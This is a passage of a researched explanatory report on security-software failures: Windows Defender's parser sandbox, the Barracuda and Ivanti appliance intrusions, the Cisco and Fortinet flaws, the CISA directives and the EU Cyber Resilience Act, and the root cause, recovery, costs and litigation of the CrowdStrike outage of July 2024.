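Microsoft fixed it in version 1.1.13704.0 of the engine. CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* advised administrators to check that their machines were downloading and installing current versions of the engine and its detection data. Automatic engine updates fix such a flaw much faster than updates that wait for an administrator, but they can also deliver a faulty engine to every customer just as fast.

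### What Defender's sandbox restricts

In October 2018 Microsoft released a version of Defender that could run its parsers in a sandbox, a process that has very few rights on the system. Microsoft describes it as the first complete antivirus product with this option. Researchers inside and outside the company had found ways to attack Defender's parsers, and Microsoft wanted to limit what an attacker could do with another such flaw.

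Microsoft split the Windows Defender engine into two processes. The original process keeps its high privileges for the work that needs them, while a second one, MsMpEngCP, opens archives and parses untrusted files. David Wagner's web server uses the same design, with its parser in a module that has no privileges.

An attacker who hijacks the second process no longer gains SYSTEM's rights. Windows confines the process to an AppContainer, which lets a program use only a short list of resources. Microsoft also blocks it from loading unsigned code and from calling Win32k, a large part of the Windows kernel that could contain exploitable flaws. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Windows Defender's Sandbox* points out that the attacker now needs a second vulnerability to escape the sandbox and control the machine. People do find such vulnerabilities, but needing two makes an attack harder, and fixing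 either one stops it.

Defender's sandbox protects the rest of the machine much better than it protects Defender's scan results, because an attacker who hijacked a parser would still control the code that examines files. The attacker could presumably report a malicious file as clean, or read other files that Defender gave the parser to scan.

Mady Marinescu of the Defender team called splitting the program into two processes a "complex undertaking" (Sheridan, 2018). An antivirus program is involved in nearly every file operation, so even a small delay in each exchange between the processes could slow the whole computer. Microsoft reduced the exchanges by letting the sandboxed process request only the parts of a file it needs. Both processes also need the detection data, so to save memory they share one copy that neither can alter while running.

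The designers also had to prevent deadlocks, in which the two processes wait for each other indefinitely. For example, the sandboxed process must not trigger new scans while it is scanning. These precautions add code and complexity to the trusted part of the product, contrary to the principle of economy of mechanism. The added code still seems worthwhile, because it handles only a few kinds of message between two known programs, while the code it isolates handles files in hundreds of formats from any source.

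It is unclear how many computers have this protection. In 2018 Microsoft offered it to people testing pre-release versions of Windows and to anyone who turned it on manually. Microsoft's current instructions explain how to enable it with a system setting and a restart, but do not state whether it is on by default in any version of Windows. Windows Report's *How to Enable Windows Defender in Windows 11 Sandbox* says it is off by default. In *windows defender in sandbox mode*, a Windows 11 user named Nyamp found the second process running and thought this was the default.

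Neither of these is strong evidence, and the answer may differ between versions. Anyone can check whether the sandbox is on by looking for MsMpEngCP in a computer's list of running processes. With the sandbox off, Defender parses files inside its privileged process, so another flaw like the one in NScript would give an attacker SYSTEM's rights, as in 2017.

Even with the sandbox on, Defender disinfects files outside it. Disinfection tries to restore a file's original contents, which requires permission to change files anywhere on the machine. Microsoft kept this work in the privileged process so that an attacker who had taken over the parser could not use disinfection to alter programs. The decision was reasonable, but it left the clean-up code with full rights, and Defender's 2026 flaws involved its clean-up functions.

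## Security appliances: Barracuda's email gateway and Ivanti's VPN

A security appliance lets its owner examine much less of the system than a computer running antivirus software does. The vendor supplies the hardware or a virtual machine, along with the operating system and security software, and the customer manages everything through a web page. Many corporate firewalls, email gateways and VPN gateways are appliances. A VPN gateway gives employees outside the office an encrypted connection to the internal network.

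An email gateway must receive messages from any sender, and a VPN gateway must be reachable from the whole internet because employees may connect from anywhere. Many of these devices also hold valuable credentials. A VPN gateway often checks employees' passwords against Active Directory, the Microsoft system in which organisations keep their user accounts, and it may need its own account to do so. *CVE-2023-2868* (2023), a report by the security firm Rapid7 on the attacks on Barracuda's email gateways, advised customers to change every directory and file-server password connected to the device, along with its private encryption certificates. In *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023), CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, was particularly concerned about customers who had managed the device with a domain administrator's account, which controls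 an organisation's Windows accounts and most of its Windows computers.

Owners have few ways of noticing an intruder on an appliance. Vendors generally don't let them log in to the underlying operating system or install endpoint security tools on it. Ivanti encrypts the firmware of its VPN gateways and forbids customers to examine them with unofficial tools, according to Eclypsium's *Flatlined*. Mandiant (2024), an incident response firm owned by Google, warned that intruders who use an appliance's built-in functions may go unnoticed because defenders probably aren't monitoring those functions. Mandiant has also found backdoors whose names and even functions imitate the appliance's own software.

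### A file name that became a command

Barracuda's Email Security Gateway scans an organisation's incoming and outgoing mail. Like the antivirus engines, it opens attached archives to inspect their contents. It used a separate program to unpack TAR archives. To run that program, the gateway's Perl code built a command as text and passed it to the system's command interpreter.

That line included the name of a file inside the archive. A command interpreter treats certain characters as instructions, and the gateway did not remove them from the name. Anyone who put a command in a file name could therefore make the gateway run it (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023, *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor*). Security engineers call this error command injection.

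A memory-safe language would not have prevented the Barracuda flaw, since Perl already checks buffer accesses. The usual remedy is to run the unpacking program directly and pass the file name as a separate argument, so that no shell interprets it.

The archives that Mandiant recovered each held five files with random contents, and only the name of the first file mattered. The emails looked like clumsy spam, and some still had unfilled placeholders. Larsen and colleagues think the attackers did this on purpose, so that spam filters would flag the emails and analysts would not look at them closely. Flagging an email did not protect the gateway, because the attack only required the gateway to receive and scan it, according to the FBI's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023).

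### Seven months inside the mail gateway

The earliest known attack took place on 10 October 2022. Barracuda learned of unusual traffic from its gateways on 18 May 2023, more than seven months later, and hired Mandiant the same day.

Mandiant calls the intruders UNC4841 and has high confidence that they were spying in support of the Chinese government. It based this on the choice of victims and on overlaps with the servers and code of other Chinese operations. Almost a third of the victims it identified were government agencies. On some gateways the intruders searched stored mail for particular people and organisations, including Southeast Asian foreign ministries and academics in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Duo's *Barracuda ESG Flaw Exploited by 'Aggressive' China-Linked Actor* reports that Mandiant described the campaign as the broadest by a China-linked group since the mass attacks on Microsoft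 Exchange in 2021.

The intruders disguised their programs as parts of Barracuda's product. One backdoor was named BarracudaMailService and monitored the mail ports until a particular packet activated it. To make another, they added a few lines to one of the gateway's email modules, which then decrypted a header field in certain messages and ran the result as a command. This let them control the device by sending it emails, which would have been hard to distinguish from the gateway's normal traffic with a network monitor.

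In one victim's network, the intruders used the gateway to scan more than 50 subnets in nine days. Larsen and colleagues saw such reconnaissance in only a few cases, and Rapid7 had seen no movement from a gateway into the network behind it. For most victims, the main loss was probably their email.

### Why Barracuda replaced the devices

Barracuda identified the flaw on 19 May, patched all its gateways the next day, and on 21 May sent the affected ones a script to cut off the intruders, according to a timeline from the Government of British Columbia. The intruders began altering their malware almost at once. Between 22 and 24 May they intensively targeted victims in at least 16 countries.

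On 6 June Barracuda told customers to replace every affected gateway, regardless of which patches it had. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the company offered free replacements and said further patches had not stopped malicious activity on some of the gateways. Nicholas Weaver, who had helped to reconstruct the Witty outbreak, told the site that the malware had probably corrupted the firmware beyond repair.

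Mandiant's published findings point to more ordinary tampering. They describe altered startup scripts, scheduled tasks and mail modules, and a kernel module that hid the intruders' programs from the list of running processes. These are all files on a disk, which a technician could in principle erase. But Barracuda would have had to find every one of them on devices that no longer reported their own state reliably, while the intruders kept adding more. Replacing the devices avoided that problem, even if the hardware was sound.

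About 5% of active gateways showed signs of compromise. Rapid7 counted roughly 11,000 gateways on the internet, which would mean about 550 were affected, although its count may include other Barracuda products. The intruders put their most persistent malware, a backdoor named DepthCharge, on only about 2.64% of the compromised gateways, or perhaps 15 devices, after Barracuda had begun to recommend replacement, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Was Prepared for Remediation Efforts in Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Attack*.

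In August 2023 the FBI called the patches ineffective and advised customers to remove all the gateways, including those with no sign of compromise. Mandiant replied that neither it nor Barracuda had found any newly compromised gateways since the 20 May patch. Barracuda was Mandiant's client, but it had given Mandiant data from every gateway in use, and the FBI's notice describes no gateway that attackers entered after patching. The patch probably fixed the vulnerability but did not remove existing intruders. Whether the FBI or Mandiant was right, owners of already compromised gateways had to replace them.

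### Two chained flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure

Ivanti Connect Secure is a VPN gateway that an earlier owner sold as Pulse Secure. On 10 January 2024, Ivanti disclosed two zero-days in it that the security firm Volexity had discovered (Rapid7, *Zero-Day Exploitation of Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure Gateways*, 2024).

The first flaw let an attacker skip the login. Some pages on the gateway have to work before a user logs in, so the software didn't require a login for requests whose address began in certain ways. But a web address, like a file path, can contain steps back up through the folders, so a request could start like one for an exempt page and end at a protected one. James P. Anderson's panel had warned against this kind of gap in 1972, saying that a check must apply every time.

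The second flaw was a command injection, like the one in Barracuda's gateway. On its own it was less serious, because only a logged-in administrator could reach the pages that contained it. But anyone on the internet could combine the two flaws to run commands on the device.

Volexity discovered the attacks in early December 2023 through suspicious movement inside the network of a customer it was monitoring. As with Barracuda, the evidence came from traffic around the device. Customers who had installed every update were still vulnerable, and Ivanti said that complete fixes would not be ready until 22 January, according to SecurityWeek's *Volexity Catches Chinese Hackers Exploiting Ivanti VPN Zero-Days*. Ivanti released the first patches on 31 January. In the meantime it offered a mitigation, which attackers learned to bypass. It later disclosed three more flaws.

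Intruders collected the credentials stored on Ivanti's gateways and used them to move into the networks behind, according to *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure*, an advisory CISA issued with the FBI and agencies from four other countries. They could often do this with remote-access and scanning tools that Ivanti had shipped on the device. In some cases they took over the victim's entire Windows domain.

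### The order to disconnect, and the intrusion at CISA

CISA can give binding orders to US federal civilian agencies. On 19 January 2024 it issued Emergency Directive 24-01, which told them to apply Ivanti's mitigation and look for signs of compromise. On 31 January it also ordered them to disconnect every Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure device by the end of 2 February. To reconnect a device, an agency had to reset it to factory settings, rebuild it with patched software, and replace its keys, certificates and passwords. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Zero Day Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure* (2024) likewise advised owners of affected devices to isolate them as far as possible.

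Attackers also breached CISA, which was coordinating the national response and presumably knew as much about the flaws as any customer. Between 23 and 26 January, days after the directive, an intruder repeatedly accessed an Ivanti gateway belonging to CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a system that held security information about chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken data, but it notified the people and companies whose information had been at risk.

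### The limits of the integrity checker

Ivanti told customers to look for intrusions with its Integrity Checker Tool. The tool calculates a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each file it examines and compares it with a list of correct hashes. This should reveal any file that an intruder has changed or added.

Eclypsium, which sells security products for firmware and hardware, decrypted the tool and found that it skipped more than a dozen folders, including one that covered an entire storage area that survives a restart. Eclypsium's researchers put a well-known attack toolkit there, and the tool reported that the device was clean. They did not establish whether an intruder could also make such a program start automatically without changing a file that the tool examines. Between April 2021 and January 2024, the main change to the tool was a longer list of exclusions, probably because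 customers complained of false alarms.

CISA found the same weakness during real investigations. Some gateways passed the check while they contained web shells, small programs that let an intruder run commands through a web page. In other cases, before anyone ran the check, intruders had restored the files they had changed. An attacker with full control of a device can also interfere with any check that relies on the device's own software. CISA therefore advised buyers to prefer VPN products that they can restore from trusted media.

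The agency also used a virtual copy of the gateway in a closed network to test how far an attacker could go. Its researchers recovered, in readable form, a domain administrator's password that the gateway had saved during setup, as well as the passwords of users who had logged in. They kept full control of the device even after a factory reset, one of the steps CISA had required a month earlier before a gateway could be reconnected.

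It is less clear that anyone achieved this outside a laboratory. *Cutting Edge, Part 3* (Lin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) described intruders who tried to survive resets and upgrades but failed because their malware did not handle a change of encryption key. Ivanti said it knew of no successful case. The laboratory result still mattered to owners because they could not independently check whether malware had survived on their own device.

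### Old components in the firmware

Eclypsium extracted the firmware from one of its own Ivanti devices by exploiting the published flaws. The device ran version 9.1.18.2 of the VPN software on CentOS 6.4, a 2013 version of Linux whose support had ended in November 2020. The Linux kernel had been out of support since February 2016. The device's copy of OpenSSL, which handles encryption, dated from December 2017, its copy of Python from August 2010 and its copy of Perl from April 2001.

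The libraries in Ivanti's Pulse Secure software had 973 known flaws, and attack code was publicly available for 111 of them, according to TechRadar's *Ivanti Pulse Secure was using decade-old Linux and outdated libraries*. The two flaws that started the crisis were in Ivanti's own web code, and a current version of Linux would not have removed them, so the article goes too far in treating the outdated libraries as the explanation for the attacks. A count based on version numbers can also include flaws that the vendor has fixed without changing the version. Eclypsium found that Ivanti had done this with the Shellshock bug in an old command interpreter.

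The age of the components is better evidence about maintenance. Symantec had let two open-source libraries fall seven years behind, while Ivanti had let most of an operating system become outdated. Old programs also tend to lack protections that make new flaws harder to exploit, and Eclypsium found few of these protections in Ivanti's firmware. Eclypsium later bought several Palo Alto Networks security appliances and also found well-known flaws in their firmware and missing security features.

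The product had been attacked before. Perez, Jones and colleagues (2021) investigated break-ins through Pulse Secure gateways in which the intruders bypassed multi-factor logins and kept their access through upgrades. Ivanti's integrity checker dates from that episode. In January 2025 Ivanti disclosed another flaw that attackers were already using (Wolfram, Murchie and colleagues, 2025, *Ivanti Connect Secure VPN Targeted in New Zero-Day Exploitation*). Ivanti credited the checker with detecting the activity on the day it occurred, so the tool does catch some intruders.

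### Cisco's firewalls in 2025, and two cases from 2026

On 25 September 2025, Cisco disclosed that attackers had chained two flaws in the VPN web server of its ASA firewalls. One gave access to pages that should have required a login, and the other was a buffer overflow that let attackers run code with full privileges. The pair closely resembles the one in Ivanti's VPN, except that Ivanti's second flaw was a command injection.

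These intruders took more trouble to hide. They switched off logging, intercepted the commands that administrators typed, and sometimes crashed the firewall to prevent analysis. On older models, they altered the software that runs before the operating system starts, so their access survived restarts and upgrades. Those models lacked Secure Boot, a feature that blocks startup code without a valid signature. The attacks on some of Cisco's firewalls largely matched Weaver's guess about Barracuda's firmware.

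CISA's Emergency Directive 25-03 gave agencies about a day to collect memory images from their exposed ASA firewalls and send them in for analysis. They also had to permanently disconnect any model that Cisco would no longer support after 30 September. Patching alone would not have been enough, because a patched firewall might still have been running the intruders' startup code.

In January 2026 attackers exploited a flaw in the firewall maker Fortinet's single sign-on service. Anyone with a Fortinet cloud account and a registered device could log in to other customers' firewalls if those customers had enabled the service. Fortinet quickly switched the service off centrally while it prepared a fix. It could do this because logins ran through its own cloud, but that arrangement had also exposed many customers to a single error.

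The second case was a flaw in Cisco's Secure Firewall Management Center, which lets an administrator control many firewalls. An attacker could make it run code with full privileges by sending data to its web interface. Amazon's security researchers found that the Interlock ransomware group began using the flaw on 26 January 2026, more than five weeks before Cisco disclosed it on 4 March. Espionage groups were behind most of the earlier attacks in this section, but criminals also use zero-days against these devices.

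Attackers can use stolen credentials to get back into a device after it has been patched. For this reason, Google Threat Intelligence Group advised customers with SonicWall remote-access appliances in 2025 to replace all credentials, even on fully patched devices.

### How common such attacks are

Google's review counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. Of these, 43 were in products for organisations, and about half of those were in security and networking products. The count gives a flaw that attackers used against a single ministry the same weight as one they used against thousands of companies. It also leaves out any flaw that nobody has detected, and detection is especially hard on appliances.

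In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant reports that 32% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 and could trace to a starting point began with an exploited vulnerability, more than with any other method. That figure covers vulnerabilities of every kind, including those in ordinary business software. It also does not describe breaches in general, because Mandiant's clients are mostly organisations with a breach serious enough to call in specialists.

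Verizon's annual breach report draws on a wider set of contributors, including police forces and insurers, and reports separately on edge devices, the equipment that connects an organisation to the internet. In the 2025 edition, 20% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. Edge devices and VPNs were the target in 22% of those, up from 3% a year earlier. Multiplying 20% by 22% gives about 4% of all breaches. Organisations had fully repaired only about 54% of the edge-device vulnerabilities that Verizon examined, and the median repair time was 32 days.

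During the Ivanti crisis, CISA advised organisations to patch within 24 to 48 hours of disclosure. Few come close to that, and even an immediate patch may be too late for a zero-day.

### CISA's directives and the Cyber Resilience Act

CISA's emergency directives on Ivanti and Cisco each dealt with one vendor after attacks had begun, whereas its binding operational directives set standing rules. One of these, Directive 23-02 from June 2023, gave federal civilian agencies 14 days to take an exposed management interface off the public internet or put a separate access check in front of it. This would have helped against the attacks on Cisco's Management Center, but it could not protect Barracuda's mail scanner or Ivanti's user login page, because both have to accept traffic from outside.

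Directive 26-02, from February 2026, covers edge devices that their vendors no longer support. Agencies have a year to remove the first group and 18 months to remove the rest. The rule is a sensible response to the Cisco attacks, which hit the oldest models hardest. But Ivanti still supported its VPN gateway in January 2024, even though it had kept using an unsupported operating system in the product. An agency that only checks when a vendor will stop supporting a product can miss unsupported software inside it.

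The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts more of the duty on manufacturers. It covers most products sold in the EU that contain software. These products must limit their attack surface and have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. Manufacturers must list the main software components for the authorities and normally provide security updates for at least five years. They must also provide a record of relevant activity inside the product, which could give owners some of the visibility that Barracuda's and Ivanti's customers lacked.

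Manufacturers can carry out the assessment themselves for most products. The Act applies stricter rules to products it lists as "important", which it divides into two classes. Antivirus software and VPN products are in Class I, and their manufacturers may still do the assessment themselves if they follow the relevant European standards in full. Firewalls and intrusion detection systems are in Class II and always need an outside assessor or a recognised certificate. Lawmakers chose these products partly because the security of other systems depends on them.

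An outside assessor would probably question an operating system that had lost support years earlier. A single unsafe line in a mail scanner is much easier to miss, and the Act does not require anyone to inspect every line. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027, and products already on the market by then are largely exempt unless the manufacturer substantially changes them. Since 11 September 2026, however, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, including older ones.

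## The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

On Friday 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company in Austin, Texas, released a faulty content update for Falcon, its endpoint security tool. The update crashed millions of customers' Windows computers in 78 minutes, and no attacker was involved. By comparison, the intruders in Barracuda's email gateways reached perhaps 550 devices in seven months. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to the update, which made Falcon try to read a 21st entry from a list that held 20.

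### A kernel driver and its channel files

CrowdStrike calls the program it installs on each computer the sensor. On Windows, part of the sensor is a kernel driver, which registers with Windows to be notified of events such as a program starting or a write to the disk. The driver can block events that look malicious. Windows loads it early in startup, so it is already monitoring events when the first user-mode programs start.

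CrowdStrike updates the Falcon sensor by releasing new versions of the program, which contain code, and by sending out channel files, which contain only detection data. It updates channel files several times a day, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), and Falcon has worked this way since its beginning. The files are stored in a folder for drivers and have names ending in .sys, as drivers do, but Windows does not run them. The sensor's Content Interpreter reads them and compares their patterns with events on the computer.

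This arrangement lets CrowdStrike respond to a new attack technique within hours without changing the kernel code. It also led the company to release the two kinds of update differently. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how each new version of the sensor went first to the company's own machines and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Channel files went out without these stages.

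Microsoft's certification had a similar gap. CrowdStrike submitted each new version of the sensor for testing with the channel files that existed at the time, so later files reached the certified driver without going through the same tests. CrowdStrike correctly stresses that this content "is configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver", but the data determined which values the kernel code looked up, and looking up a value that did not exist crashed Windows.

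### The twenty-first input

CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of its sensor on 28 February 2024. This version added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which are channels Windows programs use to pass data to each other. Toolkits for controlling compromised computers also use them.

CrowdStrike calls the addition a template type. It works much like a blank form, and this one has 21 fields. To describe a suspicious event, an engineer enters text patterns in some fields and wildcards, which accept anything, in the others. CrowdStrike sends the completed forms to customers in Channel File 291.

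When a program creates a named pipe, Windows notifies the driver. The sensor gathers facts about the event into a list of inputs, one for each field, and the Content Interpreter checks whether each input fits the pattern in its field. The file that defined the form listed 21 fields, but the code that gathered the inputs supplied only 20.

The missing input made no difference for almost five months. CrowdStrike sent out one completed form on 5 March and three more in April, all with a wildcard in field 21. Since a wildcard accepts anything, the interpreter never needed to read the missing input.

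On 19 July the company sent out two more forms to detect named pipes that it had recently seen in attacks. One had a real pattern in field 21, so the next time Windows notified the driver about a named pipe, the interpreter tried to fetch input 21.

The list held 20 memory addresses of 8 bytes each, and each address pointed to a small record describing one input. To find the 21st address, the interpreter skipped 20 × 8 = 160 bytes from the start of the list, which took it just past the end, and read the next 8 bytes. This out-of-bounds read did no damage by itself because there was memory at that position. The interpreter checked only that the value was not zero, then used it as an address and tried to read a record there. In the crash data that CrowdStrike published from one affected computer, there was no memory at that address.

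The same data suggests that the false address came from the record for input 1, which began exactly where the list ended. These records appear to start with a 4-byte length. The lower half of the false address is the number 106, a plausible length for a piece of text. The upper half matches the beginning of many other kernel addresses in the data and was probably left over from earlier use of the memory. If this is right, the interpreter read the length of input 1 as half of an address.

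The update required an input that the sensor had never supplied, although the form had listed it since February. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes the fault more loosely, stating that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21. This could be misread to mean that the update carried too much data for the sensor to hold.

### Why restarting did not help

The bad read halted the whole computer because the interpreter ran in kernel mode. CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to recover from errors caused by bad content, but Windows does not let a driver intercept this type of error. Microsoft has since begun to redesign Windows so that security tools can do more in user mode.

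The sensor stores its channel files on disk. When a crashed computer restarted, Windows loaded the driver early, the driver loaded the same file, and the next named pipe triggered the same error. Ordinary Windows programs use named pipes, so this could happen even when the computer was not under attack. The sensor checks each channel file against a stored hash before loading it, but this check only detects tampering, and the faulty file passed because it was unchanged from the one CrowdStrike had sent.

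CrowdStrike replaced the file on its servers at 05:27 UTC. Falcon's driver starts early to help it catch malware, so the faulty driver could crash a computer before it had time to download the replacement. The usual repair was to start Windows in safe mode, with a minimal set of drivers, and delete the file by hand. Technicians often had to do this at each machine in turn.

### The checks that missed the error

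CrowdStrike could have found the mismatch while building version 7.11. The definition of the form and the code that supplied the inputs were both available then, but the build tools did not check that the number of inputs matched. The company wrote a patch to add this check on the day of the outage and put it into use on 27 July. The patched tool found no other template type with the wrong number of inputs.

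Testing also missed the fault. CrowdStrike ran an automated set of 12 fixed test cases on every Windows version it supported. An engineer had chosen the contents of the test file by hand and put a wildcard in field 21, the last field, of every form. The tests showed that the new feature detected what it should, but because of the wildcards they never used that field. By 6 August, CrowdStrike had added tests that put a real pattern in each field in turn for all existing template types.

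A stress test on 5 March had the same weakness for a different reason. It was meant to show whether the new feature would slow computers down or flood analysts with alerts, so it used a form that matched every possible value. Such a form puts the heaviest load on the system but does not show what happens when one field has a specific pattern. CrowdStrike ran this test only once for each template type, so later forms did not go through it. By 6 August it had changed its procedures to test each new form.

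In July, the two new forms went through the Content Validator, a program that checks channel files before release. It compared them with the form's definition file, which specified 21 fields, and approved them. CrowdStrike calls this a logic error. The Validator checked the forms correctly against the definition, but nobody had made sure that the definition matched the sensor. CrowdStrike first changed the Validator to accept only a wildcard in field 21 of this form. A more general check, scheduled for release by 19 August, rejects any form that uses more fields than the sensor supplies.

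A bounds check in the interpreter on the customer's computer could still have prevented the crash by comparing the number 21 with the length of the list before the interpreter read from it. The sensor would then presumably have lost one detection rule and kept running. CrowdStrike added the check on 25 July and planned to make it available for all affected versions by 9 August. The same release made the sensor supply the missing input.

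CrowdStrike also had no staged rollout for channel files. By 6 August it had introduced one, with a waiting period after each stage. Customers can now choose when and where to install these updates.

The staged rollout is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it can catch errors that nobody predicted. The first group of computers would have crashed soon after receiving the July update, and CrowdStrike would have noticed them going offline. Testing the update on a single Windows machine would probably have been enough to reveal the error. The company instead relied on the March stress test, the Validator and the success of the four earlier forms, none of which had involved a real pattern in field 21.

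Delaying this update by an hour or two for a staged rollout would probably have done little harm. According to CrowdStrike's review, the update was meant to gather data on possible new techniques, although the company's earlier technical note referred to pipes that attackers were already using.

### McAfee's faulty update of 2010

Security companies had an earlier warning on 21 April 2010, when the antivirus company McAfee sent out detection data that wrongly identified svchost.exe, a core Windows program, as a virus. McAfee's software quarantined the file on many computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. These computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections, so administrators often had to repair them one at a time.

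McAfee's error did not involve a memory-safety bug. The scanner read the new data correctly and acted on it. A bounds check would not have helped, and neither would moving the scanner into user mode if it could still remove system files. A staged rollout or testing each update on every common version of Windows would have limited the damage in both the McAfee and CrowdStrike cases. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* compares the CrowdStrike failure with an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025, which began with a configuration file for a security feature.

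### Whether attackers could have exploited the bug

Soon after the outage, the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 claimed that an attacker might have been able to use the bug to gain higher privileges or run code remotely, as well as to crash a computer. If this were true, the bug would have resembled the one in Symantec's kernel unpacker, and the driver would have given attackers a way into millions of machines.

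CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) rejects claims that attackers could exploit the bug, without naming who made them, on two grounds. The first is that the bug does not let an attacker take over a program, which normally requires writing to memory or influencing which instruction runs next. CrowdStrike found that the code following the faulty read only compares the value, as text, with a pattern. According to the company, even an attacker who fully controlled the value could not use it to write anything or redirect the program.

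Critics compared CrowdStrike's interpreter to a virtual machine, a program that runs other programs, because attackers have often exploited flaws in the virtual machines that run JavaScript. CrowdStrike replied that its interpreter follows a fixed sequence of comparisons, cannot allocate memory and cannot change its own instructions. These limits make it much simpler than the script interpreter in Windows Defender and give attackers less to exploit.

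CrowdStrike also argues that an attacker could not easily get a malicious channel file onto a computer. The sensor accepts files only over an encrypted connection to a server with a particular certificate, so someone who intercepts the connection can block an update but not replace it. The sensor also checks each file's hash when it arrives and again when loading it from disk. Only an administrator can change the folder that holds the files, and the driver raises an alert if anyone tries to alter them outside the normal update process.

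CrowdStrike hired two outside security companies to review the claims, so the reviewers were not fully independent. But the published crash data fits CrowdStrike's account, because it shows a read from a bad address and no write. On this evidence, the bug itself was very probably not exploitable.

The protections around channel files are weaker evidence that a file is safe in general. They show that the file came from CrowdStrike and has not changed since, and both were true of the faulty file. An attacker who took control of CrowdStrike's release system could presumably send out a file that passed the same checks. With this bug, such an attacker could have crashed customers' computers even without being able to run code on them.

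### The spread of the outage and the recovery

The faulty file was available from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that Microsoft estimated it affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. This averages about 109,000 devices for each minute the file was available. The Witty worm took about 45 minutes to reach most of its roughly 12,000 victims. A worm has to search for vulnerable computers, whereas a security vendor is already connected to every customer's machine.

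The update hit a small share of the world's computers but caused a great deal of disruption, because CrowdStrike sells largely to big organisations. The services affected included airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency telephone lines, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). The update did not affect Macs or Linux machines.

The update went out in the early afternoon in eastern Australia and just after midnight in New York. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reports that the first signs of trouble came from Australia and that the incident grew as companies elsewhere came online in the morning. But CrowdStrike says computers that were off during those 78 minutes were not affected, so many people arriving at work must have found machines that had crashed overnight, including servers that had been left running.

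Recovery began with manual repairs. CrowdStrike introduced automated methods on 22 July, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). It reported that the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so it was close to normal by the end of July.

The 97% comes from a CrowdStrike comparison that covers all its Windows sensors, including those that never crashed, but ITPro presents it as the share of affected devices that were working again. If a third of the sensors had crashed and 3% of the total were still offline, 9% of the crashed machines would still be offline and 91% would have recovered. CrowdStrike's figures therefore probably make the early repairs look faster than they were.

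### What the outage cost

ITPro also gives the most widely quoted estimate of the damage, $5.4 billion. Parametrix, a company that models and insures against cloud outages, calculated the figure with a model rather than by adding up reported losses. The estimate covers direct losses at the 500 largest US companies apart from Microsoft, so the worldwide total was presumably higher.

Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about $500 million, nearly a tenth of the Parametrix total. CrowdStrike's share price fell 32% in the 11 days after the outage, which reduced the company's market value by $25 billion.

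CrowdStrike's own expenses had reached about $196 million by April 2026, less than 4% of the Parametrix estimate. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in the company's annual report of March 2026, records about $60 million in incident costs for the year to January 2025 and $118 million for the following year, after insurance. CrowdStrike added another $18 million in the quarter to April 2026. The total excludes the discounts, free products and longer subscriptions it gave customers, and any sales it lost. CrowdStrike reports that customers have taken longer to decide on purchases since the outage, but that it has kept most of its existing business.

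### Delta's case against CrowdStrike

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights, and its disruption lasted well into the following week. In August 2024 its chief executive threatened to sue for $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the company's liability should be less than $10 million, according to the Associated Press's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024).

Delta and CrowdStrike disagree over why the airline took so long to recover. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame outdated systems at Delta and its refusal of help, as CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports. Delta, which had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, blames the update. Both explanations could be partly right. The update caused the outage, but other US airlines received it too and suffered less, which suggests that Delta's systems or its response made the damage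 worse.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, alleging, among other things, gross negligence and unauthorised access to its computers. Security vendors' contracts usually limit what a customer can recover. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and head of a security company, told Security Management that such limits can leave a successful plaintiff with only a "nominal victory". In Georgia, however, a contract generally cannot excuse gross negligence, so Delta may recover far more if it proves gross negligence than if it proves only a breach of contract.

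Delta says CrowdStrike released the update without minimal testing or a staged deployment. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis lists the lack of staging among its findings. Delta's claim about testing is more debatable. CrowdStrike had tested the template type in several ways, but the faulty form itself appears to have passed only through the Validator before release. A court will have to decide whether relying on that one check was an ordinary mistake or something worse. Based on the public evidence, Kolochenko thought Delta would find it very hard to prove negligence.

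In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed much of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to continue, including the claim of gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). CrowdStrike had argued that its subscription agreement authorised it to update Delta's computers. According to ch-aviation, the judge found Delta's allegations of unauthorised access sufficient at this stage, partly because Delta claims that CrowdStrike secretly changed how it delivered updates. She did not decide whether the allegations were true.

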